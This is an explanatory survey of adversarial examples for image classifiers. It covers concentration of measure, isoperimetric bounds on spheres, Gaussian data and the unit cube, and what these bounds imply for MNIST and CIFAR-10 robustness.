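# Measured concentration of image datasets and whether adversarial examples are inevitable

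## Adversarial examples, error regions and how sets expand

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The inputs in this literature are mostly images, and the classifier is a program that assigns each one a label such as "dog" or "7". The change is often too faint for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) trace the subject back to at least 2005, but credit its growth to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who later published pairs of images that look the same to people but that neural networks label differently.

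Researchers have since proposed many defences, and attackers who adapted to them have broken most. Perhaps nobody has yet found the right way to train a classifier, or perhaps the data themselves limit how robust any classifier can be. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tests the second possibility on real images. Theorems establish a severe limit for some idealised kinds of data, but the limit that researchers have measured on real image sets is far milder. Both results rest on the same few definitions, which concern how fast a set grows when one adds every nearby point to it.

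### Images as points

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space. MNIST is a collection of such images, each showing a handwritten digit. *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and aeroplanes. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale every number to between 0 and 1.

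An attacker adds some change to each of these numbers. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight steps, about 3 per cent of the range. For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) uses a budget of 0.5.

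These two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different attacks. An attacker could use the whole ℓ2 budget to shift one pixel value by half its range, which would exceed the ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ∞ budget allows all 3,072 values to shift by 8/255 at once, a change with an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

### From errors to near-errors

Let μ be the probability distribution that images come from, and suppose that every image x has one true label, f\*(x). The error region E of a classifier f is the set of inputs that f labels wrongly. The risk of f is μ(E), the probability that it errs on an unperturbed input.

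The ε-expansion of E, written E(ε), is E together with every point within distance ε of it. An attacker with budget ε can turn an image into an error exactly when the image lies in E(ε). The adversarial risk is therefore μ(E(ε)), the definition used in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018). At ε = 0 it equals the ordinary risk, μ(E).

Suppose data are spread evenly over a line segment from 0 to 1, and a classifier errs on 5 per cent of them. If the errors fill the interval from 0 to 0.05, a budget of 0.1 expands it to the interval from 0 to 0.15, and the adversarial risk is 15 per cent. If the same 5 per cent is instead split into five intervals, each 0.01 wide, centred on 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each interval grows to a width of 0.21. Together they cover the whole segment, so the adversarial risk is 100 per cent even though the risk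 is still 5 per cent.

Expanding a set by a fixed distance can increase its volume by a much larger factor in high dimensions. A disc of radius 1 in the plane that grows by 0.01 on every side gains about 2 per cent in area. If a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions grows by the same 0.01, its volume is multiplied by 1.01 to the power n. That factor is roughly 2,400 in MNIST's 784 dimensions and 19 trillion in CIFAR-10's 3,072. This growth is a reason to suspect that adversarial examples are hard to avoid in high dimensions, but it doesn't by itself establish anything about either dataset, because volume is not probability and images do not fill their space evenly.

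How much an attacker gains thus depends on where the errors lie, and a designer who could choose would put them where they expand least. The concentration function gives the result of the best possible choice:

h(μ, α, ε) = inf { μ(E(ε)) : μ(E) ≥ α }

Here h is the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of a set can have when the set itself has probability at least α. On the line segment, a set expands least when it is at one end, because it can grow in only one direction, so h is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15.

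Intrinsic robustness is the highest adversarial robustness (one minus adversarial risk) that any classifier in a given family could have. For the family of classifiers with risk at least α, it equals 1 − h(μ, α, ε). Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) state this as a lemma in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. Every classifier in the family has an error region of probability at least α, so its adversarial risk cannot fall below h. For any set E of probability at least α, one can also define a classifier that gives the true label outside E and a wrong label inside it. Its error region is E, so the set that expands least yields the most robust classifier. On the segment, no classifier with 5 per cent risk can be more than 85 per cent robust at a budget of 0.1.

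This number depends only on the distribution of inputs, the norm, the budget and α. As Prescott and colleagues point out, it does not depend on the classifier's architecture or training. It does not depend on the labels either, which makes it easier to measure but will turn out to be a weakness. A limit of 85 per cent does not mean that anyone could train a classifier that reaches it, because the classifier in the argument has to label every input outside E correctly and every input in E incorrectly.

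The floor α must be above zero because a classifier that never errs has an empty error region, and expanding an empty set leaves it empty. Zhang and Evans explain that researchers set α near the error rates of the best classifiers of the day. Mahloujifar and colleagues mostly used 0.01 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10 in their 2019 measurements.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

So far, an attack has counted as successful when the changed input lands in the error region. Much of the literature defines success differently, and Diochnos and colleagues classified the definitions by what the new prediction is compared with. Below, x is the original input and x′ is a changed input within distance ε of x.

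| Definition | x′ is adversarial when | If the classifier is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ f\*(x′): the prediction differs from the true label of x′ | No adversarial examples exist |
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x): the prediction differs from the one on x | They exist wherever the true label changes within ε |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ f\*(x): the prediction differs from the true label of x | They exist wherever the true label changes within ε |

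The last column follows from replacing f with f\*, since the two are the same function for a perfect classifier. The error-region condition becomes f\*(x′) ≠ f\*(x′), which no x′ satisfies. The other two conditions both become f\*(x′) ≠ f\*(x). For example, if the top of a handwritten 4 is nearly closed, adding a little grey in the gap makes it a 9. A perfect classifier correctly changes its label from 4 to 9, yet under both of these definitions the attack has succeeded. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition partly for this reason. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) instead counts only changes that preserve the true label, so the true labelling again has no adversarial examples.

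The three definitions agree if f labels the original input correctly and inputs within ε of each other share a true label. Diochnos and colleagues call the second assumption "truth proximity". It is enough on its own to make the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions equivalent, but the prediction-change definition needs both assumptions to agree with them. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the three nearly coincide in practice, because accurate classifiers label most original inputs correctly and small changes rarely alter what an image shows.

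Outside image classification, the same classifier can look robust under one definition and fragile under another. Diochnos and colleagues worked through a case in which inputs are random strings of bits and the true label is "yes" when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true label depends on two bits, but a classifier has learned to require those two and eighteen more, so it answers "no" to almost every input. To change its prediction, an attacker must switch on all of the twenty bits that are 0, about ten on average. To cause an error, the attacker need only switch on whichever of the two relevant bits are 0, about one on average, because the true label is then "yes" and the classifier still answers "no". The corrupted-instance definition gives an average of about eight.

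Truth proximity is critical for images, and it fails for a fair share of MNIST digits at the standard budget, which lets each pixel value change by up to 0.3. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took 100 random test digits and moved each towards the nearest image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts to line the two up. They counted an attack as successful if more than 70 per cent of a human panel agreed on a new label. At the standard budget, 21 per cent of the attacks succeeded, rising to 26 per cent when the researchers made the images by hand. At a budget of 0.4, 88 per cent of the handmade images succeeded.

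Tramèr and colleagues then tested these images on a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87 per cent of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel value could alter its correct prediction. On the handmade images, its labels matched people's only 12 per cent of the time. It kept giving the original label, which counts as robust under the corrupted-instance definition and as an error under the error-region one. On CIFAR-10 the budget of 8/255 is about a tenth as large, and truth proximity is a much safer assumption there.

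Even so, most evaluations of trained classifiers use the corrupted-instance definition, because it needs only the original image's label. Researchers usually lack labels for the changed inputs, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, so they cannot check the error-region condition directly. Papers such as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still compare the new prediction with the original image's true label. The second paper defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no change within the budget produces a wrong label. Since researchers cannot try every change, they run several strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. If the attacks are weak, this count overstates the classifier's robustness.

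The limits derived from h use the error-region definition, while published robust accuracies use the corrupted-instance definition. Comparing the two is fair only to the extent that truth proximity holds.

### Two properties called "concentration"

A distribution is concentrated, as measured by h, when for small ε the ε-expansion of every set of non-negligible probability covers almost everything. This is bad for robustness because nearly every input is then close to one of a classifier's errors, wherever those errors lie. Textbooks usually define concentration using sets of probability one half, but work on robustness lets the probability α be as small as a classifier's error rate.

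Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) use "concentrated" in a different sense in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They call a distribution over n dimensions concentrated if some set S holds at least 1 − δ of the probability but has volume at most C·exp(−nε), for a constant C. Almost all the data then sit in an exponentially small part of the space, which can help robustness by leaving empty room between the classes for a boundary to pass through. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues renamed this property "localized" to avoid the clash. From here on, "localized" means small volume and "concentrated" means fast expansion.

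A localized class can occupy an exponentially small volume without being a tight clump. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, a cube with sides 1 per cent shorter than those of the unit cube has a volume of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

A localized distribution may or may not be concentrated. Suppose all dogs lie in one tiny ball and all cats in another, each class has half the probability, and the gap between the balls is ten times the attacker's budget ε. This distribution is localized but not concentrated, since the ε-expansion of the dog ball still contains only the dogs, and a classifier with its boundary halfway across the gap is perfectly robust. If the balls are moved together until all the data fit in a region narrower than ε, the data are as localized as before, but the ε-expansion of any set with positive probability now covers all of them, and an attacker can turn any dog into any cat. Pal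 and colleagues make the same point about classes that share one small region, where even an accurate classifier may not exist. Their condition for a robust classifier therefore also requires the classes to be separated. Each class must have its own small set, and hardly any of the class's probability may lie within 2ε of another class's set.

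## Why small error rates force nearby errors on spheres and Gaussian data

For a few idealised distributions, mathematicians have worked out the concentration function h exactly, and the answers are bad for robustness. Since h is a floor on adversarial risk, every classifier with error region E satisfies

μ(E(ε)) ≥ h(μ, μ(E), ε)

For example, suppose h(μ, 0.01, ε) is 0.99 for some small ε. If a classifier errs on 1 per cent of inputs, then at least 99 per cent of all inputs lie within ε of an error, whether the classifier is a neural network or a lookup table.

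Calculating h means finding the set that expands least among all sets of a given probability. Mathematicians call this an isoperimetric problem, after the question of which plane shape has the shortest perimeter for a given area. The answer is a disc. Growing a shape by a small distance adds a strip along its edge, so the shape with the shortest edge also grows least. A disc of area 1 that grows by 0.01 in every direction gains under 4 per cent in area, while a rectangle 10 long and 0.1 wide gains about 20 per cent. With probability in place of area, the shape that expands least is often different, because growing into a region where data are sparse adds little probability.

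### Gaussian data

In the standard Gaussian distribution on n dimensions, each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(t) be the probability that one such draw is at most t, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(−2.33) = 0.01.

The half-space of points whose first coordinate is at most t has probability Φ(t), because the other coordinates make no difference. Its ε-expansion is the half-space of points whose first coordinate is at most t + ε, which has probability Φ(t + ε). If the original half-space has probability α, then t = Φ⁻¹(α), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and the expansion has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε).

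Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved in 1974, and Christer Borell independently in 1975, that no other set of the same Gaussian probability expands less in the ℓ2 norm. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. As Prescott and colleagues note, it gives the concentration function exactly:

h = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

For an error region of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(α) is −2.33. Adding a budget of 2.33 gives 0, so the expansion covers at least half the data. Adding a budget of 4.65 instead gives about 2.33, so the expansion covers at least 99 per cent.

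The dimension n does not appear in the formula, but it determines how large a move of 2.33 is relative to a typical point's length. The squared length of a point is the sum of n squared draws, which average 1 each, so a typical length is close to √n. In MNIST's 784 dimensions, a typical length is 28 and two random points are about 40 apart, so a move of 2.33 is about 8 per cent of a typical length. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a typical length is 55, and the same move is about 4 per cent of it.

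A region with 1 per cent of the probability can be close to nearly every point because a point's length of 28 comes from 784 coordinates that are each only about 1 in size. If the errors fill a half-space, an attacker needs to change just one coordinate, from around 0 to −2.33.

Other arrangements of the errors put them closer still. Suppose a classifier errs on the 1 per cent of points farthest from the origin. In 784 dimensions, distances from the origin have a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so the error region starts at a distance of about 29.6. An attacker can reach it from a point at the median distance by moving the point 1.6 outward, compared with 2.33 for the half-space.

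Making the classifier more accurate moves the errors away only slowly:

| Risk | Budget at which the smallest possible expansion covers half the data | Budget at which it covers 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.28 | 3.61 |
| 1 per cent | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 0.1 per cent | 3.09 | 5.42 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |

Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1 per cent to one in a million, only about doubles the perturbation size at which an attacker can make the classifier err on half the data.

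Suppose the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image were independent Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 0.25. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would then be two standard deviations. A classifier with 5 per cent risk would have an adversarial risk of at least Φ(−1.64 + 2), or 64 per cent, so its robust accuracy could be at most 36 per cent. This calculation gives no limit for the real dataset, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours and their values are therefore far from independent.

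### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, checked whether trained networks come close to a limit of this kind, using artificial data for which they could calculate the limit. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. The task has a simple solution, because the point's distance from the center determines the answer.

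The researchers trained a standard neural network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, on 50 million points. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

Next they searched for errors near randomly chosen points. From each one, they took small steps in the direction that most worsened the network's output, moving the point back onto its own sphere after every step. The true label therefore never changed, and every point they visited was a possible input. This matters because several researchers had proposed that adversarial examples exist only away from the data, where a network has had no training.

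On the inner sphere, the nearest error the search found was 0.18 away on average. Two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. So although no errors appeared in 20 million samples, the search found errors much closer to a typical input than other inputs were.

The effect depended on dimension. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors after training, though it may have missed some. The mean distance was about 0.7 at 100 dimensions and 0.18 at 500.

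Gilmer and colleagues explained the result with an isoperimetric inequality for the sphere. Among all sets of a given probability, a cap, which is the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut, has the greatest average distance from a random point. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1 per cent of the surface begins at a latitude of 78.5 degrees. In 500 dimensions, it begins at about 6 degrees.

The latitude follows from the same arithmetic as the Gaussian case. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is approximately Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. One per cent of points therefore have a height above 2.33/√n, which is 0.10 when n is 500. Most of the other points are close to the equator, so their average distance from the cap is also about 0.10. In general, no classifier can have a mean distance to the nearest error greater than a quantity of order

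Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n

where accuracy is the share of points on the sphere that the classifier labels correctly.

At an error rate of one in ten million, this expression is about 0.23, so the measured mean distance of 0.18 is not far below the largest that any classifier with that error rate could achieve. The network's actual error rate may have been much lower, since the tests only gave an upper bound. But even an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ would allow a mean distance of only about 0.4.

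The researchers trained 60 networks to see how close trained networks come to the limit. They used three architectures, from a small network with one hidden layer to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters, and five training set sizes, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. For each combination, they trained four networks from different random starting values. At several stages of training, they measured error rates on a million random points and mean distances from 100 starting points.

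Whenever a network made enough errors for the researchers to estimate its error rate, the mean distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. The architecture made little difference. The search may miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter. The measurements suggest that the networks' errors were arranged about as well as possible, and that the networks could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

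The inequality also applies to the region that a classifier labels correctly. If that region contains 99 per cent of the probability on a sphere in 500 dimensions, at least half of all errors are within about 0.01 of a correctly labelled point. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are not a special kind of error on this data, because a small change can correct most ordinary errors too. In their view, a defender therefore cannot find a feature that distinguishes adversarial inputs from other errors.

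Each sphere is highly concentrated on its own, but the theorem covers only one sphere at a time. A classifier could make all its errors on the outer sphere and none on the inner one. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so an attacker who can move points by less than that could not reach an error from the inner sphere, and the adversarial risk would never exceed 50 per cent.

### Classifiers without errors

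A classifier that makes no errors escapes the bound entirely. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, point out that such a classifier exists for the concentric spheres. It labels a point "inner" if its length is at most 1.15 and "outer" otherwise. Both spheres are 0.15 from that boundary, so no smaller change can produce a wrong label. (Some other theorems do limit perfect classifiers, but under different assumptions about the data or the labels.)

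Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that reached zero error. Its single hidden layer squares its values, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid. After a suitable rotation of the axes, the network labels a point z "inner" when

a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

and training sets the coefficients a₁ to a₅₀₀. The network makes no errors exactly when every coefficient is between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. If a coefficient is greater than 1, for example, the ellipsoid cuts inside the inner sphere along that axis, and the network mislabels the points beyond the cut.

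When the researchers trained this network on 50 million points, every coefficient was in the correct range, and no adversarial examples remained. When they trained it on only one million, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of its coefficients were out of range.

These two results are compatible because a typical point on the inner sphere has a squared coordinate of about 1/500 on every axis, which makes the sum roughly the average of the 500 coefficients. Coefficients that are too high cancel those that are too low, so the label is nearly always correct. An attacker can undo the cancellation by shifting some of the point's length onto the axes whose coefficients are too high.

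Gilmer and colleagues found that a classifier can ignore most of the input and still be extremely accurate. In 2,000 dimensions, a rule that ignores 62 per cent of the coordinates has an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. High accuracy on random tests is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned the right rule.

Ordinary training does not necessarily keep a perfect classifier perfect. The researchers started one quadratic network with all its coefficients in the correct range and then continued training. Its average performance improved but its worst-case performance deteriorated, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. Training minimised the average loss, which a few extremely rare errors barely affect.

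A robust classifier for this data can also have a tiny but nonzero error rate. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, constructed one from the distances between training points. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and a point on one is about 1.64 from a point on the other. Linking every pair closer than about 1.49 therefore connects all the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points with no links. The classifier assigns a new point to the inner sphere if it links to the inner points. Moving the new point by up to 0.0375 almost never changes its links.

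This construction is consistent with the sphere theorem because its error rate shrinks exponentially as the dimension n grows. If the error rate is e^(−cn) for some constant c, then Φ⁻¹(accuracy) is about √(2cn). Dividing by √n leaves √(2c), which does not shrink with the dimension. Errors this rare need not be close to typical points, but in high dimensions an error rate of 1 per cent, or even one in a million, is far too high for this exception to apply.

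### From spheres to any concentrated distribution

The arguments so far require knowing exactly which set expands least, which mathematicians have worked out for only a few distributions. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that an upper limit on a quantity c(b) is enough. This quantity is the largest probability that can remain outside the b-expansion of a set of probability at least one half, or 1 − h(μ, ½, b) in the notation used here. Mathematicians have many ways of finding such a limit without identifying the set that expands least.

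The argument expands the error region E in two steps. In the first, the attacker has a budget b₁ for which c(b₁) is smaller than the classifier's risk, which is the probability of E. Let S be the set of points further than b₁ from every error. The b₁-expansion of S contains no errors, so it misses at least the probability of E, which is more than c(b₁). If S had probability at least one half, its expansion would miss at most c(b₁). So S has probability less than one half, and the expansion E(b₁) covers more than half the data.

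For the second step, E(b₁) has probability greater than one half, so expanding it by a further b₂ leaves a probability of at most c(b₂) outside. The adversarial risk with a total budget of b₁ + b₂ is therefore at least 1 − c(b₂).

For the standard Gaussian, c(b) is 1 − Φ(b), and with a risk of 1 per cent each step takes a budget of 2.33. The total is 4.65, the same as the exact answer. A looser upper bound on c(b) gives a larger total. Using the simpler bound ½e^(−b²/2) raises each step to 2.80 and the total to 5.59. Mahloujifar and colleagues accept such losses in exchange for a theorem that covers many more distributions.

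Those distributions include the normal Lévy families, named after the mathematician Paul Lévy, who discovered the first example on the sphere. A normal Lévy family is a sequence of distributions, one for each dimension n, for which

c(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n)

with the same positive constants k₁ and k₂ throughout. For a fixed b, the share of the data left outside the expansion thus falls exponentially as n grows. Solving for the budgets in the two steps shows that an attacker can reach all but a share γ of the data with any budget greater than

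√(ln(k₁/risk) / (k₂n)) + √(ln(k₁/γ) / (k₂n))

(The published theorem puts both logarithms under one root, but its proof gives this sum.) Both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The risk appears only inside a logarithm, so even a large reduction in risk changes the budget little. If the risk falls with n more slowly than exponentially, the required budget still shrinks towards zero.

The unit sphere, the unit cube, suitably scaled Gaussian data, random permutations and random rotations all form normal Lévy families. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses isoperimetric inequalities for rotations to show that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples.

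Another example is any distribution with n independent coordinates, if the size of a change is measured by Hamming distance, the number of coordinates that the attacker alters. Each coordinate can have a different distribution, of any kind. For 784 independent coordinates and a classifier with 1 per cent risk, the inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use implies that an attacker can cause an error on 99 per cent of inputs by altering at most 85 coordinates.

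Some results in this literature give the required change as order 1/√n and others as order √n. The difference comes from the scale on which each measures distance. Two random points on the unit sphere are about 1.41 apart in any high dimension, and a change of order 1/√n is enough. Two random strings of n bits differ in about n/2 places, and a change of order √n is enough. In both cases the change is a fraction of order 1/√n of the typical distance between inputs. For bits, Diochnos and colleagues calculated that when n is large, changing at most 1.17√n of them raises the risk from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. In 784 dimensions the comparison is as follows:

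| Data | Distance between two random points | Change that raises the risk from 1 to 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere | 1.41 | 0.083 |
| Standard Gaussian | 39.6 | 2.33 |
| Random bits | 392 bits | 33 bits |

A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels is a string of 784 bits, but almost no random string of that length looks like a digit. The theorem applies to real images only if their own distribution is concentrated, a question Mahloujifar and colleagues left to future work. In their 2019 paper, they observed that the general theorem is useful only if the concentration function is known, and that nobody knew how to measure it for an arbitrary distribution.

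Several works give reasons to doubt that images behave like the idealised data. Gilmer and colleagues had already found a region containing 1 per cent of MNIST digits that was much further from typical digits than a trained network's errors were. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that the theorems assume each class spreads smoothly over the space, and leave open what happens when classes are confined to small regions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry and thinks it unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because real images may lie near a structured surface of much lower dimension.

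## Bounds that hold even for perfect classifiers: the unit cube and image generators

The bounds in the previous section come from expanding a classifier's error region, so they don't limit a classifier that never errs. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) instead expand the whole region that the classifier labels as anything other than a given class. That region is large for almost any classifier, including a perfect one, so their bounds apply even when there are no errors.

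The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, so an attack on an image of class c succeeds when the classifier gives the changed image any label other than c. For a perfect classifier, the theorem therefore describes how close the classes are to one another. If it guarantees that nearly every cat image has an adversarial example within ε, then a change of at most ε can turn nearly every cat image into an image of something else.

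### Why most of a class lies near its boundary

Suppose a classifier labels every point of a space and gives label c to at most half the volume. With ten classes, at least nine satisfy this condition. The other labels then cover at least half the space. In a high-dimensional sphere or cube, the ε-expansion of any region that large covers almost the whole space. A point of class c is safe from attack only if it lies outside this expansion, so the safe region has very little volume.

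A region with little volume could still hold much of the class's probability. Shafahi and colleagues account for this with U, the class's highest probability density, scaled so that a uniform distribution over the whole space has density 1. A region of volume v can hold at most Uv of the class's probability, so if U is moderate, a safe region with very little volume contains almost none of the class.

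The bound was first derived for the unit sphere in n dimensions, where the safe share of the class is at most U × √(π/8) × e^(−(n−1)ε²/2), with ε measured along the surface. Images with values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, which is harder to handle because which shape expands least depends on the shape's volume and on ε.

Shafahi and colleagues derived a bound for the cube from the Gaussian inequality. They replace each coordinate t of a random point from the standard Gaussian distribution with the probability Φ(t). Each new coordinate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the result is a random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the replacement shrinks every distance to at most 0.4 times its original length. Expanding a set by ε in the cube therefore adds at least as much probability as expanding the matching Gaussian set by √(2π)ε,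 or about 2.5ε. If the original set fills at least half the cube, then by the Gaussian inequality at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε) of the volume lies outside the expansion, which is less than e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

Multiplying this volume by U gives the cube theorem. If a classifier gives class c at most half the cube, then with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

it either mislabels a random point from class c or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε of that point.

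(The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify as a misprint. The exponent −πε² follows from the proof, and it also appears in a summary on the project's web page, the University of Maryland's *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018).)

### What the peak density does to the bound

The formula does not include the number of dimensions, n, but the cube's diameter is √n, so a fixed ε becomes smaller relative to the cube as n grows. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the diameter is about 55, and two random points are typically about 23 apart.

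For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the formula gives 99.3 per cent. Almost every point of the class is therefore vulnerable to a change less than a twentieth as long as the distance between two random points. This case is slightly artificial, because a classifier that gives such a class at most half the cube already mislabels at least half of its points. If two classes instead fill half the cube each, a perfect classifier exists and U is 2, but more than 98 per cent of each class is still within distance 1 of the other.

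The result changes completely if the class occupies a smaller box. When a class is spread evenly over a box whose sides have length s, its volume is s to the power 3,072, and U is one divided by that volume:

| Side of the box | Peak density U | Budget at which the bound first guarantees anything | Budget at which it guarantees 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 3 × 10¹³ | 2.98 | 3.21 |
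| 0.9 | 4 × 10¹⁴⁰ | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵ | 26.0 | 26.0 |

Shortening the box's sides by 1 per cent makes the theorem useless at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For a box with sides of one half, the theorem guarantees nothing until ε is about 26, which is nearly half the diameter of the cube and more than twice the typical distance between two points of the class.

A very high peak density is necessary for robustness at small budgets but not sufficient, so a class for which the theorem guarantees nothing may still be vulnerable. Suppose two classes each fill half of a box with sides of one half. Enlarging the box to the size of the unit cube doubles every distance, and the theorem then applies with a peak density of U = 2. More than 98 per cent of each class must therefore be within 0.5 of the other class in the original box, although applying the theorem directly to that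 box gives no guarantee until ε reaches 26.

Shafahi and colleagues also proved a weaker result that doesn't depend on the peak density. If the region where a class can occur has a volume of at least ½e^(−πε²), at least one image of that class has an adversarial example within ε. This condition is still hard to meet, because for ε = 10 in 3,072 dimensions, the class must fill as much volume as a cube with sides of about 0.9. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later estimated the volumes of real image classes and found them far too small for the main theorem to guarantee anything.

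### Changes to every pixel, or to only a few

The theorem is much weaker for the ℓ∞ norm. The same formula holds, because any change with an ℓ2 length of at most ε also satisfies an ℓ∞ budget of ε. But an ℓ2 length of 8/255 is tiny in 3,072 dimensions, and at that budget the formula gives no guarantee even when U is 1.

Using Φ directly instead of the simpler bound on it gives a slightly better result. If two classes fill half the cube each, at least 6.3 per cent of each class is within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 of the other. This figure can hardly be improved. Suppose the true label depends on whether one particular pixel value is above or below one half. The attacker may change all 3,072 values, but only that one affects the label, and it is within 8/255 of one half for 6.3 per cent of points. Shafahi and colleagues likewise note that some sets expand about as slowly as their ℓ∞ formula allows,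 so the weakness comes from the cube itself and a better proof would not remove it.

The guarantee is stronger when there are many classes, because each has a smaller share of the cube and a larger fraction of its volume is near a boundary. The usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes. If 1,000 classes divided the cube equally and each was spread evenly over its share, at least 23 per cent of each class would be within 8/255 of another label by the sharper formula.

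Some attackers change only a few pixel values but may change those by any amount. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a photograph of an ox. An ℓ∞ attack that turned the label into "traffic light" left visible marks in the smooth sky, while an attack on a small set of pixels could hide its changes in the grass. For an attacker who may alter k of the n values, they proved that the vulnerable share of a class is at least

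1 − 2U · e^(−k²/n)

If two classes each fill half the cube, changing 136 of the 3,072 values is enough to create an adversarial example for 99 per cent of points. The required number grows in proportion to √n, as for Hamming distance in the previous section. High peak density weakens this result just as severely. For a class in the box with sides of one half, the formula gives no guarantee unless the attacker can change at least 2,558 values (83 per cent).

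### Ways around the theorem

Shafahi and colleagues list several reasons their guarantees could fail to apply to a real problem. The most important is an extremely high peak density, U. If the images of a class lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, the surface has no volume and U is infinite.

They suggest that the argument could still apply after adding a little random noise to every pixel value, which thickens the surface so that it has volume. An attacker would then use part of the perturbation budget for the noise and the rest to reach another class. This may help very little in practice. Suppose a class fixes 3,000 of the 3,072 values at exactly one half and lets the other 72 vary freely. Adding noise of up to 8/255 in either direction to the fixed values gives the class a volume of (16/255)³⁰⁰⁰. The theorem then guarantees nothing until ε is about 51, which is almost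 the diameter of the cube.

Pal and colleagues constructed a case on the sphere in which a very high density comes with robustness. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a fixed point P, and is so concentrated around P that every distance from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class has infinite peak density, so the sphere theorem places no limit on robustness here. A flat cut between the classes is quite robust, because an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class across it. Pal and colleagues stress that this does not contradict the theorem, which requires the data to be fairly spread out.

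A classifier could also return "don't know" on most of the cube and label only small regions around real images. The theorem would then no longer apply, because it assumes that every point has a label. An attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region, which would make the classifier less useful but wouldn't cause it to give a wrong label.

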